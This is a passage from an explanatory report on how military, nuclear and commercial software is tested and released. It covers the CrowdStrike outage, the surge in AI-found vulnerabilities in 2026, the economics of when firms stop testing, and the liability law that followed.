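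Supporters argue that the old approvals could take many months, during which troops kept using older software with known security flaws. The approvals also relied heavily on paperwork that was out of date soon after signing. Sceptics worry that a deadline encourages people to accept whatever evidence is ready. SWFT deals with security, so a program that passes quickly may still need the safety work in MIL-STD-882E. For example, a list of components can reveal a library with a known weakness, but it would not have revealed Patriot's drifting clock.

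The Air Force's rules for nuclear weapons bar continuous delivery, in which new versions go into use as soon as they pass the developer's own automated tests, for any software that needs the cross-check analysis. They allow it for other software in the same weapon system if it is strictly separated from the critical software. Information may flow out of the critical part but never into it, and automated tests must confirm after every release that nothing critical has changed. An independent team reviews the separation and the release process. The safety office can still order a new analysis after many small updates, even if nobody has changed the critical code. This separation looks like a sound way to gain speed, but designers have to plan for it from the start, and it would be hard to add to an old aircraft whose programs all share one computer.

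Changes to the operational test office have been more controversial. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its use of support contractors. He said the office duplicated work the services already did, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Supporters of the cut also complained that the office's demands for extra tests delayed weapons that troops needed.

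Democratic senators and former test officials objected that the office exists because the services cannot be relied on to judge their own purchases. Its legal duties stayed the same, so 46 people now had to review the test plans and results of well over 200 projects. The office is valuable because it can question a result that the buyer would like to accept, and its staff need enough time to understand each weapon to do that. The services' testers are capable, and some of the overlap with the office was probably wasteful, but the expected saving is small compared with what the department spends on weapons, and a single badly tested project can cost more than that saving.

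## How commercial software is tested and released

Large online firms have for years used continuous delivery, a practice the US Air Force bars for software that could help arm a nuclear weapon. A change can reach customers within hours of the programmer finishing it, and nobody outside the firm has to approve it. The firm relies on a series of quick checks, most of them automatic, and then on monitoring the new version in use.

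### One change to the food app

Suppose a large firm owns the food-ordering app, and one of its programmers adds discount codes and writes automated tests for them. These are short programs that run a piece of the new code and compare the result with the right answer. One test applies a 10% code to a $20 order and expects a price of $18. The tests take seconds and run again after every later change, so they are good at catching changes that break existing features. They can't catch a problem nobody thought of. If the programmer never imagined a customer entering three codes on one small order, no test will reveal that the price can fall below zero.

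In a field study published in 2019, researchers led by Moritz Beller recorded what 2,443 programmers did in their code editors over two and a half years. Half of them did no testing there. The programmers thought they spent half their time on tests, but they actually spent about a quarter. Some may have run tests elsewhere, such as on a company server, so the study doesn't show that half of all programmers never test. It also predates the AI tools that now write many tests.

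Next, a colleague reviews the change and may notice that the codes never expire, which the tests missed because the programmer forgot about expiry when writing both the code and the tests. Google researchers led by Caitlin Sadowski reported in 2018 that the median change at the company altered 24 lines and passed review in less than four hours, usually with one reviewer. That reviewer often works on the same product and shares the programmer's assumptions. The reviewer also sees mainly the altered lines, and so can easily miss effects in distant parts of the program.

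Continuous integration catches some of those distant effects. Several times a day, a server combines everyone's changes into one shared version of the program and reruns the tests. A test might reveal that another team's tax calculation needs the price before the discount. But the server runs only the tests people have written, and some tests fail at random even when the code is fine (12% of them in Beller's study). Programmers who see many false alarms may start to ignore real failures.

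The firm may also use random-input testing, or fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the program huge numbers of strange inputs, such as a discount code 10,000 characters long. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes and memory errors, including many that attackers could use. Unlike the inputs in EDF's statistical testing at Dungeness B, these inputs don't resemble real use, so a clean run is little evidence of how often the program will fail for customers. A fuzzing tool also usually can't detect that a price of $19 should have been $18.

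The firm then releases the new version to, say, 1% of its users. If customers place a million orders a day, this group places about 10,000. A fault that spoils one order in a hundred will appear about a hundred times on the first day. A fault that spoils one order in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing that day, but after the full release it will spoil about ten orders a day. A small trial therefore catches common faults but lets through rare ones and any that take weeks to develop.

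Monitoring tools compare the new version with the old one on measures such as crashes and completed orders. They can miss a fault that doesn't affect those numbers, such as an overcharge of a few cents. If the numbers get worse, engineers roll back, returning users to the previous version. On the firm's own servers this can take minutes. Rolling back doesn't refund customers who were overcharged, and it may fail if the new version has saved data in a form that the old one can't read.

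### An agreed amount of failure

Any release can break something, so programmers who want to add features tend to argue with the engineers who keep the service running. Google settles the argument with an error budget, the amount of failure that both groups accept in advance. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, product managers set a reliability target for each quarter, which determines the budget, and a monitoring system measures the actual result. Programmers can keep releasing new versions while some of the budget remains. If failures use it up, releases stop for a while and the engineers work on testing and on making the service more robust.

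A service promised to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days, and one promised at 99.99% may be down for about 53 minutes in a year. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target.

Google also doesn't want a service to be much more reliable than its target. The company estimates that one step up in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before. In its example, a service with revenue of $1 million would gain about $900 by going from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. Customers might not notice the improvement either, because their own internet connections fail between 0.01% and 1% of the time. When Google bought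 YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business products because YouTube was growing and changing quickly.

Counting requests gives every failure equal weight, but Google recognises that some are worse than others. In a contacts app, a missing profile picture is a nuisance, but if the app showed one person's private contacts to someone else, Google would consider shutting down the whole service while engineers fixed it. A reactor trip follows the same reasoning, that stopping is safer than carrying on with something wrong.

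Commercial services and nuclear protection systems can have similar reliability targets. A trip computer that was out of action for 43 minutes a month, at random times, would miss about one emergency in a thousand, and Sizewell B's safety case relies on the same figure for its main protection system. But an error budget needs a steady supply of requests, so that engineers can see failures accumulate and slow down releases before the failures get worse. A protection system may not face a real demand for its first ten years. Until then, a trip computer with the dead-sensor fault would look fully available, and none of its error budget would have been used. If it then failed in an accident, halting new releases for the rest of the quarter would come too late.

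### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security firm, used most of the steps described above and still crashed millions of computers in one morning. Its Falcon product includes a sensor, a program that runs on each customer's computer and looks for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs inside the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor with new code and new detection rules. New code went through automated and manual tests, and was then released to the firm's own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules were not released in stages, because they were meant to respond quickly to new kinds of attack. The firm regarded these rules as configuration data, not code.

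In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for rules about the channels that programs on one computer use to exchange messages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 crash to a mismatch between this template, which defined 21 inputs, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20. Any rule that examined the 21st input would make the sensor read memory past the end of its input list. For almost five months no rule did so, because each one had a wildcard in the 21st place, which accepts any value and so did not require the sensor to read that input.

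| Check | Why the mismatch got through |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The build tools did not compare the number of inputs defined with the number supplied |
| Twelve automated test cases | All had a wildcard in the 21st place |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule matched any value |
| Four rules in real use, March and April | All had a wildcard in the 21st place |
| Automatic check of the new rules, July | The checking program assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs |

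At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which compared the 21st input with a specific value. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the firm released them because of the stress test in March, its trust in the checking program, and the good record of the earlier rules. None of these concerned the 21st input, much as in Ladkin and Littlewood's example of the hidden maintenance mode.

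A staged release would almost certainly have caught the fault. Each computer crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a message between programs, so a trial on a few hundred machines should have revealed it quickly. CrowdStrike already had a staged release procedure but exempted the rules from it, much as a "Not Safety" label exempts a military program from analysis. Although the rules contained no code, they could make the sensor's code do something it had never done before.

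CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rule at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The economic effects were out of proportion to that share because so many large organisations used CrowdStrike. Withdrawing the rule protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed, so Microsoft posted instructions for repairing them by hand. It took ten days for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online. The next section covers the lawsuits that followed.

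The repairs to the software were simple. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs to 21, made its build tools compare the two numbers, and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It now tests every field with a specific value and tests each new rule individually. It releases new rules to a small group of machines first and then to larger groups, pausing at each stage, and customers can decide when and where to install them. The firm also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

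Comparing the template's definition with the code, as the analysts at Darlington did for every subprogram, would probably have revealed the fault before the first release. But commercial practice already had a cheap remedy that could have prevented the outage, and CrowdStrike applied it to only one of its two kinds of update. Microsoft's certification of the sensor could not replace that remedy, because the tests used the rules that were current at the time of certification.

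### What commercial firms do better

A reactor operator needs 4,603 tests without a failure to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence. A food app with a million orders a day handles that many orders in less than seven minutes. The orders are also real, so the app's owner doesn't need to build a simulator and prove that it is realistic. Each new version restarts the count, which would be a serious problem for a nuclear plant but hardly matters when the count takes minutes. For common kinds of failure, the owner may well know more about the app's reliability than a reactor operator knows about the trip computer's.

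Commercial software is also faster to repair. The corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach Dhahran, while an online firm could deliver a similar correction in an hour. Darlington's first licence allowed no changes to the software.

Small, frequent changes also make faults easier to trace. If failures jump after a change of 24 lines, engineers know where to look, and they can undo the change without losing much else. If a firm releases a year's work at once, engineers may have to search thousands of changes, some of which will depend on each other.

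All of this works only when early failures do little harm and can be reversed. The firm can refund a customer whom the app overcharged, but it can't make a leaked address private again. CrowdStrike could easily withdraw its rule, but the damage was hard to undo, so the firm had less room to learn from mistakes than its release process required. An air force could try new flight-control software on 1% of its fighters, but a failure could still kill their pilots. And a reactor operator would learn almost nothing about a trip function from a staged release, because the first few plants may run for years without needing it.

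### AI finds faults faster than people repair them

AI now writes some of the code that companies release. In the Hindustan Times opinion article *Minutes to break in, months to fix*, a code-scanning vendor estimates that AI wrote nearly half of the code running in major companies. The vendor's survey also found that organisations with the most AI-generated code were three times more likely to release vulnerable code. Both figures need some caution because the vendor sells tools for checking such code. It also reports that when an AI model scans the same code five times, the findings match only a third of the time. If that is typical, a clean AI scan is weaker evidence than a clean result from ordinary static analysis, which gives the same answer every time.

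AI has changed testing even more visibly, especially the search for vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker can use. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, connected Anthropic's AI models to their existing fuzzing system. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), this led to 271 repairs in one version of Firefox. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* reports that Google repaired 433 vulnerabilities in one update to its Chrome browser in July, compared with 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier. Google itself had found 401 of the 433.

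The June forecast in Help Net Security's headline was soon out of date. On 13 November the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Part of it comes from better record-keeping, since some organisations have been adding old entries to the catalogues, and part from growth in the amount of software.

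Microsoft's monthly updates show the same rise. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the company fixed more flaws in October alone than in all of 2020, its previous record year, when it fixed 1,261. It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier, it was fixing about 100 a month.

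Many of these faults had been in the software for years, and reviews, tests and fuzzing had missed them, so the numbers don't mean that software suddenly became worse in 2026. They are a rough measure of what commercial testing misses. Attackers use only about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, so the number they exploit has grown by less than the total. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* reports that this share has been stable, which means that attackers exploit more faults as the total rises. VulnCheck added 1,363 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities during the year.

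Fixes have not kept up with the discovery of vulnerabilities. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the public record of that work. By 2 November Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 of them as fixed. Since early September it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

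Some of the gap exists because people must check the findings before anyone can repair them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that by October Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by hand, which the company called its bottleneck. Another 4,866 findings were waiting with the programs' maintainers. Not all findings are worth a maintainer's time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor.

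VulnCheck overstated the problem when it called the figures damning. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's own data and found that only part of it held up. The public record also omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed, so the record is probably incomplete. But a gap this large is hard to explain by incomplete records alone. A volunteer with a day job can't match Microsoft, which can assign paid engineers to 1,400 repairs in a month.

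AI can also write repairs, but less dependably than it finds faults. Researchers at the security firm 1Password had several language models repair newly published, complex vulnerabilities. More than half the time, the repair failed, introduced a new weakness or did both, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes* (2026). Ed Skoudis, who heads the SANS Technology Institute, a security training college, reported excellent results when people tested the suggested repairs and had the model improve them. However, the people who would do this work are already short of time.

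Hurried repairs can also cause new failures. Microsoft issued an emergency correction for problems caused by its September update, as Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* reports. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US aviation authority within days of each other, and the aviation authority's failure grounded aircraft nationwide for more than four hours. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) relays the suspicion that the rush to repair software caused the outages, but the evidence for a common cause is thin. The research chief of Downdetector, which collects outage reports, told Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, that the cluster was partly coincidence and that the trend was falling.

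Microsoft traced its email outage that week partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, according to WFTV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Months of gradual installation had not exposed the defect, because it caused no trouble on that scale until a later server upgrade. Microsoft said that AI was not the cause.

The volume of repairs also weakens one advantage of commercial practice, because an update with 1,400 fixes is no longer a small change. Companies that depend on Windows often test each update before installing it, in case it breaks their other programs, and the cause of a failure is much harder to find among so many fixes. Delaying an update is also risky. According to VulnCheck, the median time between the publication of a vulnerability and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the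 first half of 2026. In one recent case, the first attempt came after an hour and 40 minutes. In June the US cybersecurity agency dropped its fixed deadlines for repairs, and it now tells organisations to start with the faults that attackers are already using and the machines that anyone can reach from the internet.

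## Why commercial firms stop testing earlier

The owner of the food-ordering app could find more faults before each release by testing for longer. But each extra hour costs about the same and usually reveals fewer faults, because the common ones turn up first. A firm that wants to make money stops testing when another hour would cost it more than it would save. The firm doesn't count harm whose cost falls on other people, and that alone can lead it to stop when it should test for several times as long.

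### The stopping rule

The numbers in this example are invented. An hour of testing costs $100. After t hours of testing, the faults still in the program will cause an average of 100/t failures before the next version replaces it. Each failure does $200,000 of harm. The firm bears one twentieth of that, or $10,000, in refunds, repairs and lost customers.

After 50 hours of testing, the firm expects two failures, which would cost it $20,000. Another hour of testing costs $100 and reduces that expected loss by $392, so the firm keeps testing. After 100 hours, another hour would save only $99, so the firm releases the program.

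In general, if testing costs c per hour, the expected number of failures is A/t and each failure costs L, the total cost is

c·t + A·L/t

and it is lowest when

t = √(A·L/c)

The best testing time is 100 hours if L is the firm's own loss of $10,000, and 447 hours if L is the full loss of $200,000. The second is √20, or about 4.5, times the first, whatever the values of A and c. The extra 347 hours would cost the firm $34,700 and prevent about $155,000 of harm, but the firm itself would save less than $8,000 of that.

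The result changes if testing removes failures faster. Suppose the untested program would fail ten times, and every 50 hours of testing cuts the expected failures to 37% of what they were. This is an exponential fall, F·e^(−t/T), with F = 10 and T = 50, and the best time becomes

t = T·ln(F·L/(c·T))

Multiplying L by 20 now adds a fixed T·ln 20, or 150 hours, to the best time.

| | Failures fall as 1/t | Failures fall exponentially |
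|---|---|---|
| Best time for the firm | 100 hours | 150 hours |
| Best time for society | 447 hours | 300 hours |
| Expected failures if the firm chooses | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected failures if society chooses | 0.22 | 0.025 |

In the exponential case, the firm tests for half as long as society would want and leaves 20 times as many failures as society would. In the first case, it tests for less than a quarter as long as society would want but leaves only 4.5 times as many failures.

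The failure rate would fall exponentially with testing time if all faults were equally easy to find, but real programs also contain faults that show up once in a million runs. In the data that Butler and Finelli used, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so the next fault took about four times as long to find. If this pattern holds, quadrupling the testing time cuts the failure rate to a quarter, which gives a 1/t curve. For long tests, this curve is probably a better guide than the exponential one.

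Few firms could do this calculation, because nobody knows A before the release. Managers usually set a date or a budget instead. The formula still shows whether a change would lead firms to test more or less. For instance, if AI tools cut the cost of an hour's testing to a hundredth, the total cost falls to a tenth and the best testing time grows tenfold for both the firm and society, but the firm would still test 4.5 times less than society wanted.

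### Harm that falls on others

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. He compared how countries handled disputes over cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. Four countries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that it matters who pays for a failure, even when the technology is the same.

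Some of the harm falls on people with no connection to the seller or the buyer. The economist Hal Varian observed that a computer owner might pay $100 for protection against viruses, but would hardly pay $1 to stop the same computer being used to attack Amazon. *Information Security Economics* describes a proposal from 2000 to treat insecure computers like air pollution, with tradable credits similar to those for carbon.

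The CrowdStrike outage gives a rough real-world figure for the firm's share of the harm. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports an estimate that the outage cost affected companies $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note to its annual accounts, records about $178 million of expenses from the incident up to January 2026, after insurance. That is about one thirtieth of the estimate, and a firm that expected to bear that share would test about 5.5 times less than society would want.

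The true share is probably higher, because the $178 million excludes any lost sales and the packages CrowdStrike offered customers to keep them. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that the share price fell 32% in 11 days, wiping out $25 billion of market value. An executive who foresaw this loss would have had strong reason to pay for a staged release. But the shares had recovered by early 2025, so the lasting loss was much smaller.

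### Buyers who cannot see quality

If customers could see how well a firm had tested its product, they would pay less for a badly tested one, and the lower price would make the firm bear much of the cost of the harm they suffered. Anderson used George Akerlof's 1970 theory of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, to explain why this often doesn't happen.

Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad cars worth $1,000 each are for sale. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who expects an even chance of either will pay $2,000. At that price no owner of a good car will sell, so only bad cars remain. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

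Customers can compare the menus and delivery charges of two food apps, but not that one firm tested for 100 hours and the other for 447. The second firm therefore has no way to recover the extra $34,700 it spent on testing.

Unlike used cars, software has customers who keep using it and talk about it. Ratings, free trials and yearly renewals quickly reveal an app that crashes every day. They reveal much less about a fault that stays hidden for five months, as CrowdStrike's did. A customer would also have struggled to learn beforehand that the firm's new detection rules skipped its staged release. Citing former employees, CrowdStrike's shareholders, led by the head of a $291 billion pension fund, later alleged that the firm had no test plans and no quality assurance team. The case ended before a trial could establish whether this was true.

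An outside evaluation can help buyers, but its value depends on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, its security criteria for computers, the US government evaluated the products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the seller chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, and Anderson pointed out that this encourages sellers to look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. The authorities could withdraw a laboratory's licence, but he saw little sign that they did. He had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory. Disputed cases are likely to be the worst, so his experience doesn't show how often laboratories are lax.

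### Being first, and repairing later

Anderson gave three reasons why many software markets end up with one dominant firm: a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, the first copy is expensive to produce while later copies cost almost nothing, and switching is expensive for customers. A firm that releases a better program six months late may have already lost its customers. He therefore considered it perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

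In the stopping rule, the reward for releasing early adds to the hourly cost of testing. If each hour of delay loses the firm $800 in sales, an hour of testing that cost $100 now costs $900, and the best time to stop moves from 100 hours to 33. Part of that $800 is a real loss to users, who have to wait. The rest is sales that go to a rival instead, so society loses little or nothing.

Anderson supports his argument with examples, but he did not measure how much testing firms skip for this reason. The first firm also doesn't always win the market. Google won in search despite entering years after the early leaders.

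A firm is also more willing to release a program with faults if it can fix them cheaply. A carmaker that finds a bad brake part must pay a garage to replace it in every car, while a software firm writes a patch once and copies it to a million customers for almost nothing. If patches prevent three quarters of the firm's loss from each fault, its best testing time falls from 100 hours to 50.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) modeled this choice mathematically in *Sell First, Fix Later*. They found that a firm that invests more in patching can enter the market sooner, and that a large market encourages firms to release a buggier product early, because the cost of writing the patch is spread over more copies. When two firms compete in the model, the one whose product customers value more enters earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and spends more on repairs. Its customers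 can still be better off, because they get the program sooner and better support afterwards.

The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This contradicts the common view that firms always release too soon. A likely reason is that a monopolist charges more and sells fewer copies, so it gains less from releasing early. However, in the model, bugs are a nuisance that a patch can cure, so the result does not cover harms such as a leaked address or an airline losing its computers for days.

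### Licences that disclaim liability

Most commercial software licences limit what the seller owes if the program fails, often to the price the customer paid. American courts have generally enforced such terms. In 1993 the builder M.A. Mortenson used Timberline's software to prepare a bid for a hospital project, and a fault made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the fault and had sent some other customers a corrected version. The Washington Supreme Court nevertheless held in 2000 that the licence limited Mortenson's damages to the fee it had paid.

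CrowdStrike normally promises that its cloud services will match its online help documents and "general industry standards that are reasonably applicable". This standard depends on what other firms do, so it gives no firm a reason to test more than its competitors. CrowdStrike reported no material costs from such promises in its accounts, even in the year of the outage. Its lawyers told Delta Air Lines in August 2024 that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, while Delta puts its loss at about $500 million.

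Limits on liability can also benefit buyers by keeping prices down. A firm that sells a $50 program to a million people can't know that one of them will use it to calculate a bid for building a hospital. If the firm had to cover that customer's losses, it would have to charge every customer for the insurance. The builder knows how much money depends on the bid and can check it by hand. The case for limiting liability is much weaker when the seller knows about a fault and the buyer doesn't, as with Timberline.

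### What poor testing costs

The best-known estimate of the total cost of inadequate software testing comes from a 2002 study published by the US standards agency NIST. It put the cost at $59.5 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the American economy. Users bore $38.3 billion of this and developers $21.2 billion. The study estimated that feasible improvements in testing would save $22.2 billion, a little over a third of the total.

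The researchers surveyed makers and users of design software in the car and aerospace industries, and of electronic payment software in banking. They asked what bugs cost them, compared those costs with an ideal case in which developers find every bug at the stage where they introduce it, and scaled the result up to the whole economy by number of employees. Only 14 developers took part, and the scaling is rough because a hotel or a farm doesn't use software the way a carmaker does. The total also leaves out disasters and deaths. It is a reasonable guess at the everyday cost of bugs two decades ago. The most useful finding may be that users bore nearly two thirds of that cost.

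Herb Krasner's report for the Consortium for Information & Software Quality, an industry body, put the cost of poor software quality in the United States at $2.41 trillion for 2022, or about 9% of the economy. That share is about fifteen times NIST's, probably more because the two studies counted different things than because software got worse. Krasner mostly combined other people's estimates of the costs of cybercrime, failed projects and the upkeep of old systems, and more testing would prevent only part of these. Some losses may be counted twice, and one of the report's sponsors sells testing tools.

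Estimates for a single incident are easier to check. The insurer Parametrix estimated the losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion by modelling direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The estimate leaves out smaller firms, foreign firms, and travellers who missed holidays. Delta's claim accounts for almost a tenth of the total, and CrowdStrike disputes responsibility for much of Delta's loss.

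These figures are only totals, so a firm can't use them to work out how much more it should test. It would need to know how much harm the next hour of testing prevents.

### Why reactor operators and weapons makers go on longer

The food app earns money from the day it is released, however little the firm tested it, but a reactor earns nothing until the regulator accepts the evidence. The stopping rule is therefore of little use to the reactor's operator, who keeps testing until the regulator is satisfied.

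A commercial firm that loses money every day its product is late tests less. At the Darlington nuclear station, one month of delay cost five times as much as all the verification of the shutdown computers. But Ontario Hydro couldn't start the station without the evidence from that verification, so the delay was a reason to put more people on the checking.

A military buyer has a different kind of power because it is often the only customer, employs engineers who understand the product, and can write the tests into the contract. It can send its own checkers into the developer's office to judge what it is buying, which buyers in a market for lemons can't do. But it can also decide it wants the equipment soon, as the Ministry of Defence did with the Chinook.

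Firms in both industries can often pass the cost of testing on to someone else. A regulated electricity company recovers its approved costs through customers' bills, and the taxpayer reimburses a defence contractor on a cost-plus contract and pays it a profit as well. By the same formula, a firm that passed on nine tenths of the cost of testing would test about 3.2 times as long as one that paid for it all, which may be longer than is sensible. Some suppliers can't pass on their costs this way. Constellation sells power from Limerick at market prices, and a contractor with a fixed-price contract pays for its own overruns.

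The law protects these firms from being ruined in court after an accident, so that threat doesn't explain why they test more. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners together provide about $16 billion for the victims of an accident through insurance and a shared fund, and their liability ends there. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥23.4 trillion, or roughly $160 billion. If an American accident cost as much, the whole industry would pay a tenth of it, and an operator guided only by that share would test about a third as much as it should. The operator would also lose a reactor worth billions of dollars, which is a strong incentive to test. Abolishing the cap would have a limited effect, because no company has $160 billion. Japanese law sets no limit on an operator's liability, but the owner of Fukushima still needed government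 money to pay.

American military contractors have similar protection from liability. In a 1988 case about a Marine who drowned in a helicopter, the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government didn't.

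In both industries, the pressure to test comes mostly from people who can withhold approval before a system is used. This makes sense where a failure could do more harm than the firm could pay for, since the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that would be bankrupt anyway.

### When less testing is the right amount

Many users would rather have a cheap program with some bugs now than a better one next year. If users of the program in the invented example together lose $800 for every hour they wait, the best testing time for society drops from 447 hours to 149, so a firm that stops at 100 hours is no longer far from it.

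The NIST study offers some support for this view. It found that realistic improvements in testing would remove only about a third of the cost of bugs, which implies that most bugs would cost more to prevent than to tolerate, at least with the methods of 2002. The study also counted only the cost of bugs, not the benefit of getting the software earlier. Google uses similar reasoning to set its error budgets.

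Strict rules would also have side effects. A large company can afford a department to produce test records, but a new competitor may not be able to, and the volunteers who maintain open-source programs can't.

This defence works well when the people who accept the risk also suffer the failures and know roughly how often they happen. Customers of the food app are in that position, because they notice when dinner doesn't arrive and can order elsewhere. A passenger stranded at an airport in July 2024 had not chosen CrowdStrike and had probably never heard of it. The airline had chosen it, but could not see how the firm tested its rules. For this kind of harm, continued sales are poor evidence that the firm does the right amount of testing.

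### The law in December 2026

American courts have so far left most of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage where they fell.

| Who sued | Main complaint | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | The firm misled them about its testing | Dismissed in January 2026, and the judgment is final |
| Airline passengers | Negligence and public nuisance | Dismissed in June 2025; an appeal failed in 2026 |
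| Delta Air Lines | Gross negligence, computer trespass, breach of contract and others | A judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025 |

The shareholders lost because they could not show an intent to defraud. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that the judge also held that mismanagement alone does not give shareholders a claim.

The passengers' case failed for a reason unrelated to software. The Airline Deregulation Act stops states from regulating airline services, and the judge held that it also blocks state-law claims against an airline's software supplier. The passengers asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). By September, one of them had asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that appeals courts disagree about how far the act reaches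 (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

Delta's case matters most for software firms because it may show whether a contract's cap on liability still applies when a customer alleges gross negligence. In March 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence.

Other customers have turned to their insurers. *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) describes a dispute over United Airlines' policy, which makes the airline absorb the first $50 million. Its insurer alleges that United has already recovered money from third parties and is trying to collect twice.

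The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A licence cannot exclude this liability. The directive treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The European Commission also proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

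Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that under these rules a court can order a firm to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the firm refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Test records will therefore matter in court. A firm may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries can restrict this defence, and it will become harder to use as AI tools find more faults. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) points out that a firm also can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the firm's own update caused it, or if the firm failed to supply an update needed for safety. Later repair, once a convenience for the seller, therefore becomes close to a duty.

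However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. A customer could claim if the food app dropped a note about her nut allergy and she ended up in hospital, but not if it overcharged her. An airline whose computers crashed couldn't claim under the directive either. For the harms it covers, the effect could be large. If the firm in the invented example bore a fifth of the harm instead of a twentieth, its best testing time would double to 200 hours.

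Most EU countries were late turning the directive into national law. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 countries under way and 13 showing no significant progress. In March, Germany's parliament began debating a bill that was due to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that the government had not even published a draft. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally can't sue a company on the directive alone, so the old rules will last longer in some countries than in others.

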